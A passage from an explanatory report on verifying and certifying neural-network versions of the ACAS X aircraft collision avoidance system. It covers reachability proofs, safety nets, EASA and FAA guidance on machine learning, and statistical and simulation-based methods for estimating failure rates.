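A "strong left" or "strong right" advisory means a turn of 3.0° per second, but the published model also uses 3.5 without explaining the difference. This could be a misprint, although Irfan and colleagues repeat the figure in the slides for their conference talk. If the analysis used 3.5, most of the results describe a drone that turns more sharply than its advisory requires. Only the coaltitude proof with a guaranteed 820 ft would then cover a drone that obeys a strong advisory exactly, because only that proof allows the error of 0.5° per second needed to include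 3.0.

The proof also applies only to these networks. Irfan and colleagues trained them on an early prototype table, which differs from the official ACAS sXu table. Networks trained on the official table would need their own proof, as would the vertical half of the system and the logic that chooses between vertical and horizontal manoeuvres.

### Tests by other groups

No outside group appears to have repeated the analysis on the sXu networks. The closest tests used the older ACAS Xu prototypes. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed ten encounters from start to finish, including a head-on approach and two tail chases. They used five of the 45 prototype networks, those for aircraft at the same altitude, and checked each encounter with two verification programs. With the first program, they let the ownship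 start up to 100 ft from its expected position along each axis. With the second, they allowed up to 5,000 ft along one axis and 200 ft along the other. They found all ten encounters safe with both programs, although the first ran out of memory on one tail chase until they limited the uncertainty to a single axis. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), a later journal article on the same five networks, also reports safety in every scenario.

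Bak and Tran, who both co-wrote the ten-encounter study, later found collisions in the same set of networks. The two results are compatible. The earlier study's checks were rigorous but covered only ten encounters, each with fixed speeds and headings, while the later search covered the full range of both. Even random simulation produced an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs when the aircraft were at the same altitude. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) noted that researchers usually used these networks to test single advisories, and proposed a new benchmark of whole encounters.

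One of Bak and Tran's collisions was probably caused by how the prototype networks represent the intruder's bearing. They take it as an angle, which jumps from −180° to 180° as the intruder passes directly behind. A few seconds before the collision, the bearing made this jump and the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right". The sXu networks, like those for HorizontalCAS, instead take distances ahead and to the side, which do not jump. That choice may have removed a source of bad advisories as well as making the reachability analysis easier. However, the intruder's relative heading is still an angle and can jump in the same way.

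Marabou has also exposed faults in a network outside the ACAS X family. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how the avionics company Collins Aerospace used Marabou to check a collision avoidance network from Boeing. That network had learned by trial and error in simulation, so there was no table of correct advisories to compare it with. It had already flown in a controlled experiment with two small aeroplanes. Marabou confirmed that the ownship always turned away from an intruder less than 2,750 m off and flying in the same direction. But the ownship did not always turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum permitted distance. The network behaved as expected in only one of six typical encounters.

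### Safety nets

Irfan and colleagues accepted that their networks sometimes disagree with the table and tried to show that the disagreements are harmless. Another approach, called a safety net, removes the disagreements by adding a small table that stores the inputs on which the network differs from the original table, along with the correct advisories.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS at the German Aerospace Center. They ran the trained networks on every state in the original table and stored each state where the network's advisory differed from the table's. In flight, the system would round the encounter to the nearest state in the table and look it up in the safety net, using the network's advisory if it found no entry. A less accurate network makes the safety net larger, but the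 final advisories still match the table at all of the table's states.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| States in the original table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| For comparison: one byte per state | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

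Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB of memory that a full ACAS Xu table would need, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS. But the full table covers many more encounters than either imitation. Compared with the imitations' own tables, the savings are roughly eightfold for HorizontalCAS and fivefold for VerticalCAS.

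Even those tables are larger than they need to be for this purpose, because they store a score for every advisory, while the new networks learn only which advisory is best. A list of the best advisory for each state, at one byte per state, would take less space than either the tables or the networks, as the last row shows. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would cut the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the list. Without the scores, a system also can't do the averaging that ACAS X relies on when its sensor readings are uncertain.

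The guarantee of agreement applies only at the stored states. Between them the system relies on rounding, whereas the original HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS tables interpolate between neighbouring scores. Damour and colleagues published an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu in 2021 that gave a stronger guarantee. They divided the encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verification programs to check the network throughout each one, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft already at the same altitude. The number of states is also an obstacle. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would give about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against treating them as size estimates for a certified system.

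A safety net makes certification easier if a regulator has already accepted the table, because the developer then only has to show that the new system gives the same advisories, which a computer can check state by state. Christensen and colleagues argue that this would meet several of EASA's objectives for learning assurance. But the combined system would also reproduce any weakness in the table. When they allowed for a turn-rate error of 0.1° per second, Irfan and colleagues could prove their sXu network safe from any starting altitude but could not prove the table safe. If they had forced that network to match the table everywhere, they might not have been able to prove it safe either.

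### The official version is still a table

Irfan and colleagues describe the official ACAS sXu logic as a table, available from the standards organisations RTCA and ASTM International. ASTM International announced that SC-147, the RTCA committee responsible for collision avoidance, would write the system's minimum operational performance standard. ASTM has a broader standard for how well small drones must detect and avoid other aircraft. The current edition, ASTM International's *ASTM F3442/F3442M-23* (2023), names ACAS sXu as its intended reference architecture.

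The table version of ACAS sXu had flown by 2020, and Irfan and colleagues mention plans to fly the network version too. It is unclear whether that flight took place. Christensen and colleagues, who review the research on ACAS X networks up to 2026, mention neither a flight nor an approval of one.

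## 2020 to 2026: Regulators' guidance on machine learning and the arguments offered to meet it

A company seeking approval for a neural network version of ACAS sXu would have to agree with a regulator on what evidence could replace tracing code to requirements. EASA has been working on this question since at least 2019. In 2024 the FAA published a plan for answering it, and meanwhile it decides what evidence to accept project by project. Researchers at Stanford and the aviation company Xwing have proposed an approach that relies on estimating how often a network fails.

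### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA developed its approach in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software using machine learning. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and studied a network that guides landings from camera images. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied a network that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting process.

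Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V. Going down the left side, they break the aircraft's requirements into smaller ones until they can write code. Going up the right side, they test the code, then the system, then the aircraft. A neural network needs extra steps for its data and training, which add a second V and turn the drawing into a W:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers set out what the system must do and which part of that the learned model must deliver.
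2. **Data.** They collect and label separate datasets for training, validation and testing, following the requirements.
3. **Preparation for training.** They choose the types of model to try, the measures of performance and the rule for picking a winner.
4. **Training.** They train the candidates, compare them on the validation data and keep the best.
5. **Verification of the trained model.** They run the chosen model on the test data, which played no part in training. They estimate how well it will handle new inputs and pass any failures to the team that assesses the aircraft's safety.
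6. **Implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one that trained it.
7. **Verification of the deployed model.** They check speed and memory use, and check accuracy again in case the conversion changed it.
8. **Independent check of data and learning.** They confirm that the data met the requirements and that the team used the data correctly throughout.
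9. **Verification of the requirements.** They test the whole system against the requirements from step 1.

Proofs like those for the ACAS sXu networks would count as evidence at step 5, but step 7 could invalidate them. Developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits to save memory. That rounding can change an advisory, so a proof about the trained network doesn't automatically apply to the network on the aircraft. Step 2 is unusually easy for a network that copies a table, because the table supplies the right answer for every stored state, while no collection of runway photographs can be complete in that way.

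### The FAA's learned and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in flight. The ACAS X networks are all learned AI. A developer can check a learned system once, as part of the design, and repeat the checks for each update. A learning system has no fixed version to check, so the safety case would have to cover the learning itself. The FAA treats that as a research topic and gives it lower priority.

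The agency expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they specify results. Equipment must perform its intended function, and the designer must reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The software guidance supporting the regulations has a gap, because it relies on traceability that a network's weights cannot provide.

The FAA plans to fill this gap step by step. A company with a low-criticality application works out with the agency what evidence is needed, in an "issue paper" for that project, and the resulting criteria inform later projects. Once it has enough experience, the FAA plans to issue general guidance, first for low-criticality systems and then for more critical ones. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

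One of the first applications the agency wants to study is using AI to efficiently compute solutions to equations that are otherwise too slow to solve in flight. The ACAS X networks do something close to this. The roadmap also describes ACAS X itself as a product of machine learning, which is a loose use of the term. A computer derived the accepted table from a model that engineers had written, so the table's approval sets little precedent for a network trained on examples.

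The FAA and NASA have been studying three "overarching properties" as a possible alternative to traceability. A developer would argue that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs (intent), that the system behaves as specified (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. For a collision avoidance network, the developer would have to show, among other things, that unexpected advisories never lead to a near mid-air collision, which is roughly what reachability analysis attempts.

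### What is binding and what is draft in late 2026

Manufacturers must follow the general airworthiness regulations and any special conditions an agency attaches to a particular project. Most of the documents written specifically for machine learning are plans or drafts.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service (*Navigating the Runway*).

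The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2). EASA (2026) summarised this scheme for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A network that advises a pilot would probably count as Level 1, but a small drone that carries out its own advisories might count as Level 3. EASA has addressed Level 3 only in the latest draft of its concept paper, a non-binding guidance document. EASA (2026) opened the draft for comment until 12 August.

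In its roadmap, the FAA promised drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo by the end of 2024, and papers on particular uses of machine learning in early 2026. It is unclear whether the agency has issued any of them. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, but it would list none whether the agency had finished the documents or never released them.

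The most specific document is a standard that SAE International, a US engineering body, is writing with EUROCAE, to be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The joint committee, formed in 2019, began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes a first edition limited to supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) that finishes before the system enters service. Networks trained on the ACAS X table would fit this description. Boeing's collision avoidance network, which learned by trial and error, could be covered only by a later edition.

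The first edition also goes no higher than Level C, so a developer cannot use the standard if a safety assessment finds that a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. After publication, regulators would still have to accept the standard before a company could rely on it.

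### The framework from Xwing and Stanford

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) wrote in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that their work was already supplementing an autonomous cargo aircraft's certification process with the FAA, before the new standard was ready. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing the aircraft, and Moss was a doctoral student at Stanford.

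Their assurance argument depends only on showing that the learned component fails rarely enough for its job in the aircraft. They treat the network as a black box and judge it only by its performance. They consider methods that analyze a network's internals, such as Reluplex and Marabou, too slow for the large networks that process images. New network designs also appear too quickly for anyone to certify each type.

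The framework asks a company for four kinds of evidence:

- **Requirements.** The company lists the conditions in which the component will operate and how often each occurs. A conventional safety assessment then sets the design assurance level and the highest acceptable probability of failure.
- **Data.** A separate team keeps a certification dataset that the developers never see. Images from one landing can't appear in both the training set and the certification set.
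- **The model.** The company records the network's structure, settings and weights, so that an inspector can rebuild exactly the same network.
- **Performance on the aircraft's computer.** The company checks the converted network for speed and errors, then estimates its probability of failure.

Durand and colleagues consider records of the training data good practice but less critical for approval, because the same data could produce many different networks. EASA's process is stricter on this point, because step 8 requires checking the training data as well as the result.

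They demonstrated the framework on a network that finds the runway in camera images. Other parts of the aircraft check the network's output, and the safety assessment put it at Level C, with at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. To keep the example simple, they varied only the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and assumed a probability distribution for each.

They then used Bayesian safety validation, a method Moss had developed with colleagues. A program picks a combination of angle and distance, simulates the camera image and records whether the network finds the runway. The program fits a surrogate to these results. The surrogate is a simple statistical model that predicts success or failure for every other combination, and the program uses it to choose the next combination to test. Finally, the program averages the surrogate's predictions, giving likelier conditions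 more weight.

After 33 rounds the estimate was 0.0058, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had stopped early to show what a company could do after a bad result. The company could improve the network or switch it on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the limit.

A regulator would probably question how the example counts failures. The limit applies to a whole approach, during which an aircraft passes through every distance on its way down, but each test uses a single random distance. A network that always failed at 3 nautical miles would fail on every approach but in only a small share of the tests. The tests also did not vary conditions such as weather and light, so the surrogate does not account for them. Durand and colleagues report that EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient.

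### Why testing alone falls short

A surrogate would be unnecessary if a company could simply test the network until it was confident. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

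The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches, Xwing would therefore need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Its certification dataset held 3,488 images from nine flights. Images from the same flight resemble one another, so they are not independent trials. If each flight counts as one trial, nine perfect flights rule out only failure rates above about 28 per cent. (With so few trials, the 3/n shortcut is too rough, and this figure comes from the full equation.)

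For airliners, regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Any change to the software would cast doubt on the evidence from earlier hours. DO-178C avoids this problem because it sets requirements for how engineers build and check the software instead of requiring a measured failure rate.

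### Looking for rare failures

The same arithmetic applies to simulated flights, although they are cheaper than real ones. Kochenderfer's group has used two methods to learn more from each simulation.

ACAS X researchers simulated dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and used importance sampling to correct for this. They weighted each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real probability of encounter x and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

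Suppose strong gusts occur on one flight in 10,000 and cause a failure on one in ten of those flights. The true failure rate is one in 100,000, so ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 runs to produce one failure. A researcher instead puts gusts into half of 1,000 runs and sees 50 failures. The researcher weights each failure by the true frequency of gusts divided by their frequency in the simulation, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

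But the researcher also ran 500 simulations without gusts and saw no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate in calm air could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, which is 600 times the estimate. The estimate is reliable only if the researcher was right that gusts are the main danger.

Adaptive stress testing, which Kochenderfer developed with Ritchie Lee and others, searches for failures using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors, a slow pilot response or a turn by the intruding aircraft. It scores points for bringing the aircraft closer to a near mid-air collision and loses points for improbable disturbances, so it tends to find plausible failures. Durand and colleagues note that the method suits systems that make a series of decisions, and that nobody had extended it to networks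 that process single images.

Adaptive stress testing gives examples of failures but no overall failure rate, and a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist. Any mistake in the simulator also carries over into the results of both methods. Reachability proofs cover every encounter, but only under narrow assumptions.

### How far the existing standards stretch

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a company could certify a small network under the existing rules, without a new standard or a new kind of proof, if a failure would have only minor effects (Level D). The argument does not extend to Level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply.

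The FAA's roadmap suggests that Level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could make a small drone lose control, and it calls small drones ideal for gaining early experience with AI. Although ACAS sXu is meant for small drones, a safety assessment could well assign a higher level to a network for it, because collision avoidance also protects the people in the other aircraft. Level C would rule out Dmitriev and colleagues' approach, and Level B would rule out the first edition of ARP6983 as well.

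### Expertise and independence

At the AIAA SciTech Forum in Orlando, apparently in January 2026, Kochenderfer said that there were "no well-established methodologies to validate artificial intelligence", Aerospace America reported. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

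He told the same panel that regulators often lack deep technical expertise at first and rely on universities and federally funded research centres. He has worked at both kinds of institution, at Stanford and Lincoln Laboratory. He also said that companies are best placed to know the limits of their technology, but that the engineers who develop a system should not necessarily be responsible for all of its validation.

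The Xwing framework only partly meets that concern. It keeps the certification data away from the developers, but the team that holds the data can work for the same company. The company also chooses which conditions to test and what probabilities to assign them, and the estimate of failure depends heavily on both.

Stanford has influenced regulators mainly through research, standards work on ACAS X and teaching. NASA has funded a Stanford-led project on safe aircraft autonomy with learned components. In 2025 the university began teaching students how to validate AI systems, and Kochenderfer's group has put the lectures, course materials and a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, online for free. Kochenderfer told the panel that most universities have not yet realised they need to teach the subject.
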